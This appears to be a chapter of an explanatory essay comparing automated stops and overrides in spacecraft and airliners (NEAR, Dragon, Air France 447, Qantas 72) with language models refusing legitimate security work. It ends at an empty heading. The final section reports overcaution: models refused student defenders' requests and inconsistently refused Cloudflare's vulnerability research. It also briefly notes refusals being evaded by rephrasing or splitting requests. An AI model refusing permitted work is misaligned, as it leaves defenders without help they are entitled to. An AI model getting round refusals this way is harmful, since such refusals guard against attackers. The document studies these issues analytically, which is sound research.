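The recorder lost power, which erased its detailed records of the thruster firings, the sensor readings and the spacecraft's orientation. This loss was the main difficulty for investigators, who spent about six weeks rebuilding the timeline from fragments in the other computers' memories. These held partial lists of the commands and protection rules that had run, and the highest and lowest values of certain measurements, with the times they occurred.

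When contact resumed, all three gyroscopes, which measure rotation, were in a coarse, noisy mode meant for very fast spins. They normally enter that mode only when the spacecraft turns faster than about 11 degrees per second. One surviving record showed that they were not in it 11 seconds after the abort, so the engine's jolt could not have put them there directly.

The operators had made the abort harder to investigate by overwriting some of the memory and failing to copy the rest. In February 1999, two months after the abort, one of the main flight computers rebooted for unknown reasons, and any evidence in its uncopied memory was lost.

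The biggest remaining puzzle was why the dumps had gone on for so long, and the investigators drew a fault tree to work through the possible causes. Where Melcher and colleagues had calculated probabilities, they tried to rule out the branches one by one. The three main branches were:

- The spacecraft really was turning too fast, perhaps because of a leaking thruster or liquid sloshing in the tanks.
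- It was turning slowly, but faulty sensor data made the momentum appear high.
- A computer had a hardware or software fault.

A leaking thruster was very unlikely, because each had two valves in series and both would have had to stick open. Sloshing was harder to dismiss, because the oxidizer tanks were about half full, which is close to the worst case. The available models were too crude to show how much sloshing had contributed.

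For the software branch, a small team examined about 80,000 lines of control code. They lacked the resources for a complete review but found 17 errors, including the one that had restarted the warm-up timer. When a wheel reached its maximum speed, the software could treat it as stationary. The calculated momentum then dropped below the safe level, which cancelled the warm-up until the wheel's speed changed. Several of the errors could have prolonged the recovery or wasted fuel, but even together they didn't explain what happened.

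### Simulations that never matched

Investigators also ran more than 128 simulations, most on a simulator that ran the actual flight code on ground copies of the flight computers. The simulations reproduced the first 47 minutes reasonably well, up to the end of the second dump. After that, the simulated spacecraft always recovered fairly quickly unless investigators added another fault.

Investigators got the best match in simulation by adding noise to the gyroscope readings. The noise made the calculated momentum seem high, which triggered one dump after another. But the noise had to be seven to ten times higher than the levels measured on NEAR's gyroscopes. Investigators also had to force the simulated gyroscopes into their noisy mode, because the simulated spacecraft never spun fast enough to trigger it. The dumps continued until they reduced the noise.

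The dumps on the real spacecraft had also stopped twice, for 1.5 and 2.3 hours, before resuming. Reproducing those pauses would have required the noise to fall and rise again, and the investigators could think of no credible reason for it to do so. The maker assembled a similar gyroscope for testing, but it was available for only a few days. The equipment to test it while rotating was unavailable, so nobody could check whether fast rotation made the noise much worse.

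With enough adjustment, a simulation can match an event for the wrong reasons, so it was right not to treat the noise as the explanation. The simulator could also produce failures that the real spacecraft would have prevented. In one run, a thruster stayed on for more than 30 seconds, but the spacecraft had circuits to stop this that the simulator did not include.

Hoffman and colleagues found that the low limit caused the abort and the missing command started the tumble. There is little reason to doubt either finding, since the 1997 burn had produced a similar jolt and every simulated abort with the faulty script went wrong. The team found no evidence that a hardware failure had prolonged the recovery. But they could not explain why switching to the backup computer failed to end the trouble, and they said their explanation was incomplete.

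They also wrote that the spacecraft's protective software had "performed every action it was designed to perform". Yet it had not stopped the kind of fuel loss it was meant to prevent, and they called this a clear design flaw.

### Dragon's broken-off approach, 2017

On 22 February 2017, an uncrewed SpaceX Dragon carrying cargo to the International Space Station broke off its approach. NASA's *SpaceX Dragon Rendezvous and Docking Waved Off for Today* (2017) says the onboard computers triggered the abort after detecting an incorrect value in the data on Dragon's position relative to the station. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2017) from the same day gives the cause as a bad "state vector" (the figures for the station's position and motion) that had been sent to Dragon.

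The Los Angeles Times (2017) quoted NASA's spokesman, Rob Navias, as saying that Dragon "did exactly what it was designed to do". So did NEAR, but Dragon's stop was sound and NEAR's was miscalibrated, because only Dragon faced the danger its check guarded against. Dragon was approaching an occupied station with faulty navigation data, whereas NEAR's limit was there to guard against uncontrolled sideways thrust, which wasn't occurring.

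Bad data set off Dragon's abort, but the stop is better judged as sound caution than as a malfunction. The malfunction lay in whatever produced the data. Dragon's software detected that something was wrong, whereas the drone's software acted on a false reading from an iced wind gauge. According to Spaceflight101's *Dragon Cargo Craft aborts ISS Rendezvous, New Attempt Thursday*, engineers initially suspected that the state vector had disagreed with the satellite positioning data that Dragon was receiving. A disagreement like that doesn't show which figure is wrong, but either way Dragon's position was uncertain.

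A later audit supports this. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Commercial Resupply Services to the International Space Station* (2018) examined SpaceX's software development and, according to Foust's *NASA Will Pay More for Less ISS Cargo Under New Commercial Contracts* (2018), attributed the abort to an "uncertified software tool". SpaceX therefore needed to fix its tools and procedures. Loosening Dragon's check would have made the next bad state vector more dangerous.

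Stopping was also much safer for Dragon than for NEAR. Dragon was about 1,200 metres below the station and four kilometres behind it, and would pass safely underneath without firing its engines. It could circle back for another attempt, and the crew captured it the following morning, according to NASA's next daily report.

A badly set limit need not do much harm either, if the spacecraft can stop safely. In September 2025 the main engine of a Cygnus XL cargo ship shut down early on two burns on its way to the space station. NASA attributed the shutdowns to a conservative safeguard in the software settings, and AP's *Northrop Grumman Cargo Ship Reaches the International Space Station a Day Late* (2025) notes that it was the first flight of this larger version of Cygnus. As with NEAR, the limit was too strict for a burn the operators had little experience with. Unlike NEAR, Cygnus stayed under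 control after the engine stopped, and it arrived one day late.

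## Air France 447 and Qantas 72: an autopilot that let go and a flight computer that overrode its crew

A spacecraft in safe mode can often wait hours or days for instructions. An airliner has to keep flying, so when its autopilot stops, the pilots must take over within seconds, whether or not they know why it stopped. The pilots of Air France flight 447 lost control after such a handover, and all 228 people on board died. In nearly the opposite failure eight months earlier, the flight computers on Qantas flight 72 acted on false data and pushed the nose down while the captain was trying to raise it.

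### Ice in the speed probes

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC, the Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, near the top of a cloud layer. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the next few minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using flight recorders that searchers raised from the Atlantic floor 23 months after the crash.

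An A330 measures its speed with three Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. The faster the aircraft flies, the higher the pressure in the tube, and computers calculate the speed by comparing this with the pressure of the surrounding air. The probes are heated, but in some high clouds ice crystals enter faster than the heater can melt them. The measured pressure then falls, which lowers the calculated speed. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

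Just after 2:10, two of the three calculated speeds dropped within two seconds. The speed on the left-hand display soon fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot's computers discard any speed that differs too much from the other two, and they need at least two valid sources to work. They no longer had two, so the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, followed a few seconds later by the automatic thrust control.

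Earlier flights show why this rule makes sense. On two A330 or A340 flights that lost reliable speed readings, the autothrust stayed connected and the engines swung between 48% and 100% of their rated fan speed. On two others, pilots re-engaged the autopilot when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. The BEA warned that the autopilot could then move the controls in ways that didn't suit the aircraft's real speed. Ice can block several probes at once, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is right.

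The drop in speed also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. An A330's sidesticks send electrical signals to flight control computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. In "normal law", the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Normal law prevents this even if a pilot holds the stick all the way back.

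The computers abandon normal law if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, because an aircraft doesn't slow down that fast in cruise. On flight 447 they switched to "alternate law", which has a stall warning but no stall protection, at the same moment that the pilots had to start flying by hand. Alternate law also made the roll controls more direct, while pitch commands worked much as before.

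### What the pilots saw and did

The disconnection alarm was the pilots' first sign of trouble. The aircraft began to roll to the right in light turbulence. The pilot flying, who had 2,936 hours of experience compared with his colleague's 6,547, took the controls, overcorrected the roll and pulled the nose up. According to the BEA's simulation of the first 54 seconds, his inputs caused most of the climb that followed. If he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have gradually banked, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little.

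Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other pilot said, "we've lost the speeds". He had identified the symptom correctly, and Airbus had a procedure for this that neither pilot called for. They should have turned off the remaining automatic aids and set a known pitch and thrust, which keep an aircraft within a safe range of speeds even without a speed reading.

The screen that lists failures was little help. A check in the flight control computers, designed specifically to detect blocked probes, had triggered the change of control law. But the screen listed only the consequences, including the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law, and there was no message about unreliable speeds. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

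The flight director may also have misled the pilot flying. It displays a pair of bars that show how to move the nose and wings to follow a chosen path. The bars disappeared when the computers lacked valid data and came back when two airspeed readings agreed. Before the autopilot disconnected, they showed how to hold altitude. By 2:10:26 they showed how to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, about the aircraft's actual rate of climb, and later at 1,400. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed the bars, believing they would keep the aircraft level.

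The left-hand speed display was correct again by 2:10:36, after 29 seconds of wrong readings, but the aircraft had already lost about 50 knots in the climb. The other pilot told the pilot flying several times to descend, and the pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, though not enough to stop climbing. The other pilot then went back to looking for the fault. He switched the right-hand display to a different source of speed data, which unintentionally left the pilot flying with a wrong speed reading for longer.

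At 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning sounded. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. Full thrust can help at low altitude, but at this height the engines had too little spare power, and only lowering the nose would have restored a safe speed. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. In the 46 seconds before the stall warning, an alert for leaving the assigned altitude had sounded for 34 seconds. Two very brief stall warnings just after the autopilot disconnected may have made the pilots doubt the long one.

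The warning then stopped, although the stall had become much deeper, because all the measured speeds had fallen below 60 knots. The software treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid in that case, since the sensors need enough airflow to work. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he seems to have reacted by pulling up, which silenced it. The captain had returned to the cockpit by then, and the intermittent warning made it harder for him to work out what was happening. The aircraft hit the ocean at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

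### Thirteen earlier flights

The BEA compared the accident with 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise.

| | Thirteen earlier flights | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected on its own | All 13 | Yes |
| Changed to alternate law | All 13, one of them temporarily | Yes |
| Stall warning | 9 | Yes |
| Crew used the unreliable-speed procedure | None | No |
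| Longest period of wrong readings | 3 minutes 20 seconds | About 1 minute |
| Change in altitude | About 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents of up to 3,500 feet | Climbed about 3,000 feet, then stalled |

The disconnection alone did not make the crash inevitable. Flight 447 had wrong readings for less time than at least one earlier flight that continued safely. The earlier crews mostly kept the nose near its cruising position or descended, and all of them later got the autopilot back.

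However, engineers were counting on pilots to recognise the loss of speed readings and apply the procedure, and none of the 13 crews on these flights had applied it. Four had not even identified the problem as unreliable speeds. None of the aircraft had strayed far from its path, which hid the crews' failure and, according to the BEA, led the airline, Airbus and the regulators to think the procedure had reduced the risk.

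Efforts to reduce the risk focused mainly on the probes. Air France had begun fitting a newer model and modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. The European regulator had examined the icing problem and decided not to make the change compulsory.

Thirteen safe flights are also weak evidence about rare failures, as with SpaceX's trials of its destruct software. The flights weren't a random sample either. Five airlines provided the data, and the BEA left out several other known events because it had too little information about them.

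One flight outside the 13 was more like flight 447, because its pilots also reacted violently at first. In November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, but they responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

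The BEA's investigators thought another crew would probably also have been surprised at first, failed to use the procedure and not responded to the first brief stall warnings. Other crews had found these warnings surprising and often disbelieved them. The investigators found it much harder to explain why the pilot flying kept pulling up. They ruled out a badly adjusted seat with reasonable certainty, but could only suggest other explanations, such as stress, a fear of overspeed or his earlier wish to climb above the clouds.

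### Can a stop be sound if the pilots don't know the reason?

The autopilot's disconnection is best judged as sound caution, like Dragon's aborted approach in 2017. The probes malfunctioned, but the software correctly detected that the speeds could not all be right, and it would have been dangerous for the autopilot to keep flying with false speeds.

One could object that disconnecting an autopilot is only reasonable if somebody can take over. The BEA set out what engineers need to ensure before they rely on a crew to deal with a fault. The signs must be believable, and noticeable enough to interrupt what the pilots are doing. Pilots must be able to identify the fault quickly and must have practised the immediate actions until they are automatic. Nothing in the cockpit should point them toward a different action.

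Flight 447 met few of these conditions. The alarm was noticeable, but it indicated only that the autopilot had disconnected. Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable speeds in a simulator within the previous year, but the exercise simulated a failure shortly after take-off, and some Air France pilots recalled that it produced no failure messages. On Flight 447, the copilots were at high altitude with a screen full of messages, and the flight director was guiding them to climb.

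The objection is a strong criticism of the handover, but it doesn't show that the autopilot was wrong to disconnect. If Airbus had made the autopilot tolerate larger disagreements between airspeed readings, the next aircraft with iced probes might have kept flying on autopilot with false speeds. Better training and a clear message about the speeds would improve the handover without creating that danger.

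The handover could in principle have been more gradual. The procedure the pilots should have followed needs only a fixed pitch and thrust, not a speed reading, so an automatic mode could have held these while displaying the fault to the pilots. But the computers could not determine that ice was the cause or predict that it would soon clear, and an extra mode would have been another thing the pilots could misunderstand.

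The BEA also pointed out that two planned safeguards, the procedure for unreliable airspeed and the recovery from a stall, had failed together. Both relied on the crew first controlling the aircraft and then working out what was wrong, so neither worked once the pilots were confused. Redundant computers have the same kind of weakness when a single cause can make them all fail.

A stop can therefore be sound even if the pilots don't know why it happened, as long as they can fly safely without knowing. The earlier crews managed this by making few changes. But if the right response depends on the cause, the designers need to make sure the pilots can identify the cause in time.

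### Qantas 72's two sudden dives

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet. It had three air data inertial reference units, which calculate values such as speed, altitude and angle of attack and send them to other computers. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of these units began sending brief false values, or spikes, at 12:40:26 local time. The autopilot disconnected within seconds, and the pilots began receiving a stream of warnings, most of them false.

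The autopilot's disconnection did little harm here, but the flight control computers are separate from the autopilot and keep working when a pilot flies by hand. Two minutes after the trouble began, they reacted to false angle-of-attack readings by pushing the nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, which had no effect at first.

The command lasted less than two seconds. The nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft dropped 650 feet, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the computers pushed the nose down again, this time to 3.5 degrees, and the aircraft lost about 400 feet. The pilots diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

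The dives injured nine of the 12 crew and at least 110 of the 303 passengers. Twelve people had serious injuries, and 39 others needed hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and people not wearing one were much more likely to be hurt.

### How the spikes got through the filter

The flight control computers received an angle-of-attack reading from each of the three units. When the readings agreed, the computers used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed too much from the other readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds instead.

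This filter completely blocked a single brief spike. But a second spike could get through if it arrived when the 1.2 seconds ran out and the computers went back to live readings. The table below shows what happens when the second spike arrives at different times after a first spike at time zero.

| Second spike | What the computers are using | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Live readings after 1.2 seconds | No effect |
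| At 0.6 seconds | The stored value | No effect |
| At 1.2 seconds | Live readings, just restored | The false reading gets through |
| At 3 seconds | Live readings, with the check working | The computers go back to a stored value |

If the true angle of attack is 2 degrees and the first unit falsely reads 50 degrees, the average of the first two units is 26 degrees, which would be far into a stall. The computers lower the nose to prevent a stall, although the aircraft is flying normally.

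Taking the middle of the three readings would have avoided this, since the middle value of 50, 2 and 2 is 2. The same A330 computers normally used the middle value for airspeed, and Melcher and colleagues suggested a similar alternative to averaging for their rocket's pressure sensors. Averaging has advantages, such as smoothing out small differences between sensors. And a middle value gives no protection when two of the three readings are wrong, which can happen when ice affects Pitot probes.

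Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, and none of them revealed the flaw. The ATSB concluded that Airbus had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes from one unit. In more than 28 million flight hours, this was the only flight on which the flaw is known to have caused a dive. The certification rules allow for some very rare failures with a "hazardous" effect, and the ATSB judged that the design met them despite the flaw, because the failure was rare enough and its effects were limited enough.

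The two dives count as malfunctions. Bad data triggered them, and a software flaw let the data through. On STS-51-F, both temperature sensors on the engine had failed, but Qantas 72 had two units that worked normally throughout the flight. The dives were therefore wrong given the available evidence as well as the facts, like the landing of a drone whose software ignores a second, working wind gauge.

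### The fault that investigators could not explain

The ATSB could explain how the spikes led to a dive, but not fully why the unit produced them. It found that the unit's processor had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, for example by labelling an altitude as an angle of attack. The unit's self-tests weren't designed to detect this kind of error in its air data, so other computers received the false values as valid ones.

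Once the fault began, it continued until somebody turned off the unit. The unit worked normally after a restart, which made the fault very hard to study. Investigators tried to reproduce it. According to Australian Aviation, their tests included a flight around the Harold E. Holt naval communication station near Learmonth to see if its transmissions could have caused the spikes. CAPA (2009), an aviation research firm, reported that investigators still had no explanation in November 2009, more than a year after the accident.

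In its final report, the ATSB found that a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference were all unlikely explanations. A high-energy particle in the atmosphere might also have struck one of the processor's chips and disturbed it, but the ATSB had too little evidence to tell. A particle strike is more plausible because the other explanations are unlikely, but that isn't direct evidence of one, so the investigators were right not to adopt it by default.

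There were two other known cases in more than 128 million hours of operation. One, in September 2006, involved the same unit on the same aircraft. The other, in December 2008, involved a different unit on another Qantas A330. Neither caused a dive. Two of the three cases involved the same unit, which would be very unlikely if all units were equally prone to this failure. The ATSB concluded that a rare trigger had probably acted on a slight hardware weakness shared by only a few units. It found no link to how Qantas configured, operated or maintained its aircraft.

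The unit's manufacturer could not remove the unknown cause of the false data, so it changed the self-tests to make them more likely to detect the fault. Airbus redesigned the filter so that similar spikes would no longer cause a dive, which it could do without knowing why the data were false. The verdict on the flight control computers is also firm, because it does not depend on the origin of the bad data, which remains unknown.

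CAPA also reported that the ATSB played down links between this accident and flight 447. Both involved A330s with bad air data, but on flight 447 the computers detected the bad data and removed the stall protection, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. The computers on Qantas 72 kept the protection and used it when there was no stall to prevent. Making a system quicker to withdraw its protections would reduce errors like the one on Qantas 72 but risk more like the one on flight 447.

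### Bilbao, where no sensor failed

Stall protection can also override pilots when the sensors are working. On 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 was landing at Bilbao in gusty winds when a gust quickly raised its angle of attack and activated the protection. The pilots pulled back to raise the nose and abandon the landing, but the computers limited their commands. The aircraft hit the runway hard enough to collapse its nose gear. Everyone on board survived.

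The protection is best judged miscalibrated. The gust was real, but the protection reacted too strongly to a brief change close to the ground. Removing the protection would have been a poor remedy because a real stall at that height could have been much worse. Airbus changed the software instead.

### An automatic landing with conscious pilots

Garmin's Autoland system is designed for the opposite handover, from pilot to automation. If the pilot can no longer fly, it chooses an airport, sends radio messages and lands the aircraft. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers landed near Denver.

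KOAA's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated tech*, an early local news report, said that the pilot had been incapacitated. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later said that the pilots were conscious and capable throughout (Aviation A2Z, 2025).

Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) gives the operator's account in more detail. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. An automatic emergency descent began, and the pilots then allowed Autoland to continue.

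The early confusion may have come from the system itself. According to Particle News, its automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation". A controller who heard these calls and could not reach the pilots would have had little reason to doubt them. Flight 447's pilots got no explanation for the disconnection, whereas these radio calls gave one that was apparently wrong.

Based on the operator's account, the landing is best judged as sound caution. People without extra oxygen at that altitude can become confused and pass out within minutes, so a sudden loss of pressure is a good reason to start descending and to suspect that the pilots need help. The system could still have been wrong about the pilots' condition, even though the emergency was real.

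The pilots' decision to leave the system on should be judged separately. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, they made it after putting on their masks. Unlike the captain of Qantas 72, they apparently had a choice. Even if they could have landed the aircraft themselves, letting a working system do it could be reasonable while they were wearing masks and dealing with an unexplained failure.

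This account comes mainly from the operator, which has an interest in defending its pilots. AIN (2025) provides some indirect support for the pressure failure, reporting that the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, an altitude that would suit a King Air whose pressurization still needed repair.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it was investigating, according to AVbrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*. In its first statement, the FAA confirmed that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that Autoland had been activated. The US National Transportation Safety Board said it was collecting information to decide whether to investigate, according to a statement reposted on the forum Aviazione Civile.

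The most useful evidence would be a record of the cabin pressure, the pilots' actions and the exact condition that activated Autoland. If the pilots were already responding to its prompts when it took over, the trigger was probably miscalibrated or faulty. If they hadn't responded because they were busy with their masks, the case that the takeover was a sound precaution would be much stronger.

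## AI models that refuse legitimate security work, and tests of whether agents stop at the right time

Engineers set the limits at which an A330's autopilot disconnects, and investigators could look them up after an accident. Nobody writes down the point at which a language model refuses a request, because the model learns it in training. Researchers usually have to find it by sending many requests and recording which ones the model refuses.

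Legitimate requests are hard to recognize in computer security because attackers and defenders ask about the same things. Someone who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart may want to remove it or to write a better version.

### Refusals in a student cyber-defence contest

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 exchanges between students and language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders at a sanctioned event, so helping them would have been legitimate.

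The researchers, who work at the AI company Scale AI, counted 291 refusals, or 12.2%. Among the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack) and 34.3% for malware analysis. The models refused no requests about analysing logs. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, attributes this to such requests sounding little like an attack.

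To test the effect of wording, the researchers listed 11 words common in descriptions of attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". They also looked for signs of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side).

| Requests | Refused | Compared with | Refused | Same requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containing a listed word | 30.5% | No listed word | 11.2% | No |
| Stating authorisation | 21.8% | No authorisation stated | 11.6% | No |
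| Listed word and authorisation | 50.0% | Listed word only | 28.7% | No |
| Stating authorisation | 21.8% | Rewritten to remove it | 13.7% | Yes |

The first row gives the study's main result, a refusal rate 2.72 times as high for requests with a listed word as for those without one. The two groups contain different requests from different moments in the contest, although Campbell and colleagues call them "semantically equivalent". A student who writes "exploit" may well be asking for riskier help than one who doesn't, so the ratio can't isolate the effect of the word.

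The listed words also account for few of the refusals. The published percentages are consistent with the models refusing 36 of about 118 requests that contained a listed word. The other 255 refusals, nearly nine in ten of the total, were for requests with none of these words. The 50% in the third row comes from only about ten requests.

Another analysis in the paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained programs to predict refusals and scored each by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A program given only the listed words and signs of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests that were close in meaning to harmful ones, whether or not they contained particular words. That is more sophisticated than checking for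 banned words, but the models still refuse legitimate requests from defenders.

### Did stating authorisation cause refusals?

The last row of the table comes closest to a fair comparison. When the researchers removed the authorisation from refused requests but kept the technical content, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

In one example, a student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The model refused when the tool was for "a cybersecurity competition try-out", to train "our cyber athletes", but helped when it was for "a cybersecurity challenge", to "enhance our skills". The two versions differ in several words, and the second still mentions a challenge, so it is hard to say which change made the difference.

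Rewriting only the refused requests creates another problem. A model's answers vary between runs, so it would probably have answered some of these requests on a second attempt without any rewriting. Running the unchanged requests again would have shown how much of the fall in refusals was due to chance, but the paper reports no such check.

The published refusal rates are also uncertain because the researchers used a program that counted refusals by searching replies for certain phrases, including "could be used for" and "potentially malicious". Useful advice on hardening a system could easily mention blocking "potentially malicious" traffic, and the program would have counted it as a refusal. Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and labelled 35% as refusals, while the program labelled 50%, so the true rates are probably lower than the published ones. The errors may be concentrated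 in tasks where a good answer mentions danger, which makes the 43.8% refusal rate for hardening especially uncertain.

The study is still good evidence that these models refused some legitimate work, but weaker evidence of how often or why they did.

### The case for caution when a model can't check who is asking

A model usually receives only text, and anyone can type "I'm on the blue team". The researchers knew that every request came from a contest, but that information wasn't available to the models. Whether a refusal was reasonable caution therefore depends on what the request itself revealed.

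Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why stating authorisation might backfire. It may signal that the request is sensitive, or the models may have learned that attackers often make such claims. The second could be a reasonable response to the evidence. Roughly one contest request in 20 mentioned authorisation. Suppose that genuine defenders elsewhere mention it equally often, that attackers do so in one request out of five, and that one security request in 100 comes from an attacker. Bayes' rule then gives

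P(attacker | claim) = 0.01 × 0.20 ÷ (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 3.9%

The claim makes an attack about four times as likely, but 96% of the people making it are still genuine. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if helping one attacker does about 25 times as much harm as turning away one defender. That is plausible for a request to write working ransomware, but not for a request to explain a firewall setting.

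On this reasoning, what a person asks for should matter more than who they say they are. Fichman, Bodenheimer and colleagues (2026), at the AI security company Irregular, similarly argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that refusal policies should weigh the risk of helping an attack against the benefit to defence. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* adds that policies relying on topic bans or stated intent are easy to evade, for example by splitting a harmful job into several innocent-looking requests.

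Campbell proposes that the surrounding system signal to the model when a user is authorised, so that the model doesn't have to rely only on a sentence in the prompt. If the system checks the user's credentials, an attacker can't pass as authorised just by typing a claim. Briggs and Scheutz's robot had the opposite problem from these models, since it accepted a promise to catch it even though it couldn't check whether the promise was reliable.

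The contest data can't show whether the models struck the right balance between helping legitimate users and refusing attackers, because none of the people asking were attackers. The study measured only false refusals, so a model that helped everyone would have had a perfect score.

### A refusal that went away

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed to do the same work on the same code after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, the model found and confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a program demonstrating them, then gave a different answer when staff framed the request differently.

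This version of the model lacked the additional safeguards of Anthropic's public models, and Cloudflare attributes the refusals to the model's own behaviour, so a separate safety classifier is unlikely to have caused them.

If the change was irrelevant, the danger was the same both times, so at least one of the two answers was wrong. There is no sign of a broken part or bad data, so malfunction is an unlikely explanation. Misalignment is possible, but a model trying to obstruct this work would have had little reason to agree after a trivial change. Most likely the model is miscalibrated, and whether it refuses depends on details unrelated to the risk. If Cloudflare had asked only once, the refusal might have looked like sound caution.

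However, Cloudflare also found that the same request could get different answers on different runs. If a model refuses a request half the time at random, a refusal followed by an acceptance will occur in a quarter of all pairs of runs, even if nothing changes between them. An investigator could test for this by running the request 20 times in each environment. A fall from 18 refusals to two would mean that the environment mattered, while ten refusals in each would suggest that the original difference was due to chance.

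Either result would suggest miscalibration, but the fixes would differ. In the first case, developers would need to train the model to ignore the irrelevant detail. In the second, the request is close to the boundary, so they would need to move the boundary away from legitimate work.

Inconsistent refusals also provide little protection. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, independently on each run, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one answer. An automated defence system that asks once has a 20% chance. Cloudflare concluded that the model's own refusals were too inconsistent to be a complete safety boundary. Campbell and colleagues worry that a defensive agent that can't rephrase a refused request may fail silently and leave a system exposed.

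### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

A model could refuse a harmless request because it mistakes the request for a harmful one, or it could recognize that the request is harmless and refuse anyway. The reply may be the same in both cases. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell the two cases apart in open Llama and Qwen models.

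The researchers recorded each model's internal activity at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. Recordings from the first point clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of what the model did next, while those from the second clustered by whether the model refused. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its recordings tended to fall in the harmless group at the first point and the refused group at the second.

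The researchers then tested whether these patterns affected behaviour. They subtracted the model's average activity for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones at the first point to get a "harmfulness direction". A similar subtraction at the second point gave a "refusal direction". Adding either direction to the model's activity made it refuse harmless requests.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, they added a question to each request about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", as though the model still judged the request harmless.

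The result for the refusal direction is weaker than the one for harmfulness, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse, and the direction might only make such words more likely. In the comments on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be shallow, producing the words of a refusal without any broader concept of declining. The harmfulness result doesn't have this problem, since that direction moved the answer away from "No".

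*HARC* (2026) builds on this distinction by extracting both directions in two small open models and using training to link them, mainly to make the models harder to trick into giving harmful answers. If the method works as intended, a refusal would also be a more reliable sign that the model had registered the request as harmful.

For a single disputed refusal, an investigator could check which group the request falls into at the first point. If it falls into the harmless group, that would suggest developers need to fix the link between the model's assessment and its reply. If it falls into the harmful group, the next questions would be why the request looked dangerous and whether better evidence about the user would have changed that.

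One reading would not be conclusive. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on this principle and tested it on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past a Qwen model's refusals. It caught 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of risk, so an investigator would need comparison requests about security. The method requires access to the model's internals, which Anthropic has for Mythos Preview but an outside user normally doesn't.

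Even if the request clearly registered as harmless, there would be several possible explanations for the refusal. The model might have refused because it lacked the knowledge to answer, or because it had some aim that its developers did not intend.

### Why a test needs both sides

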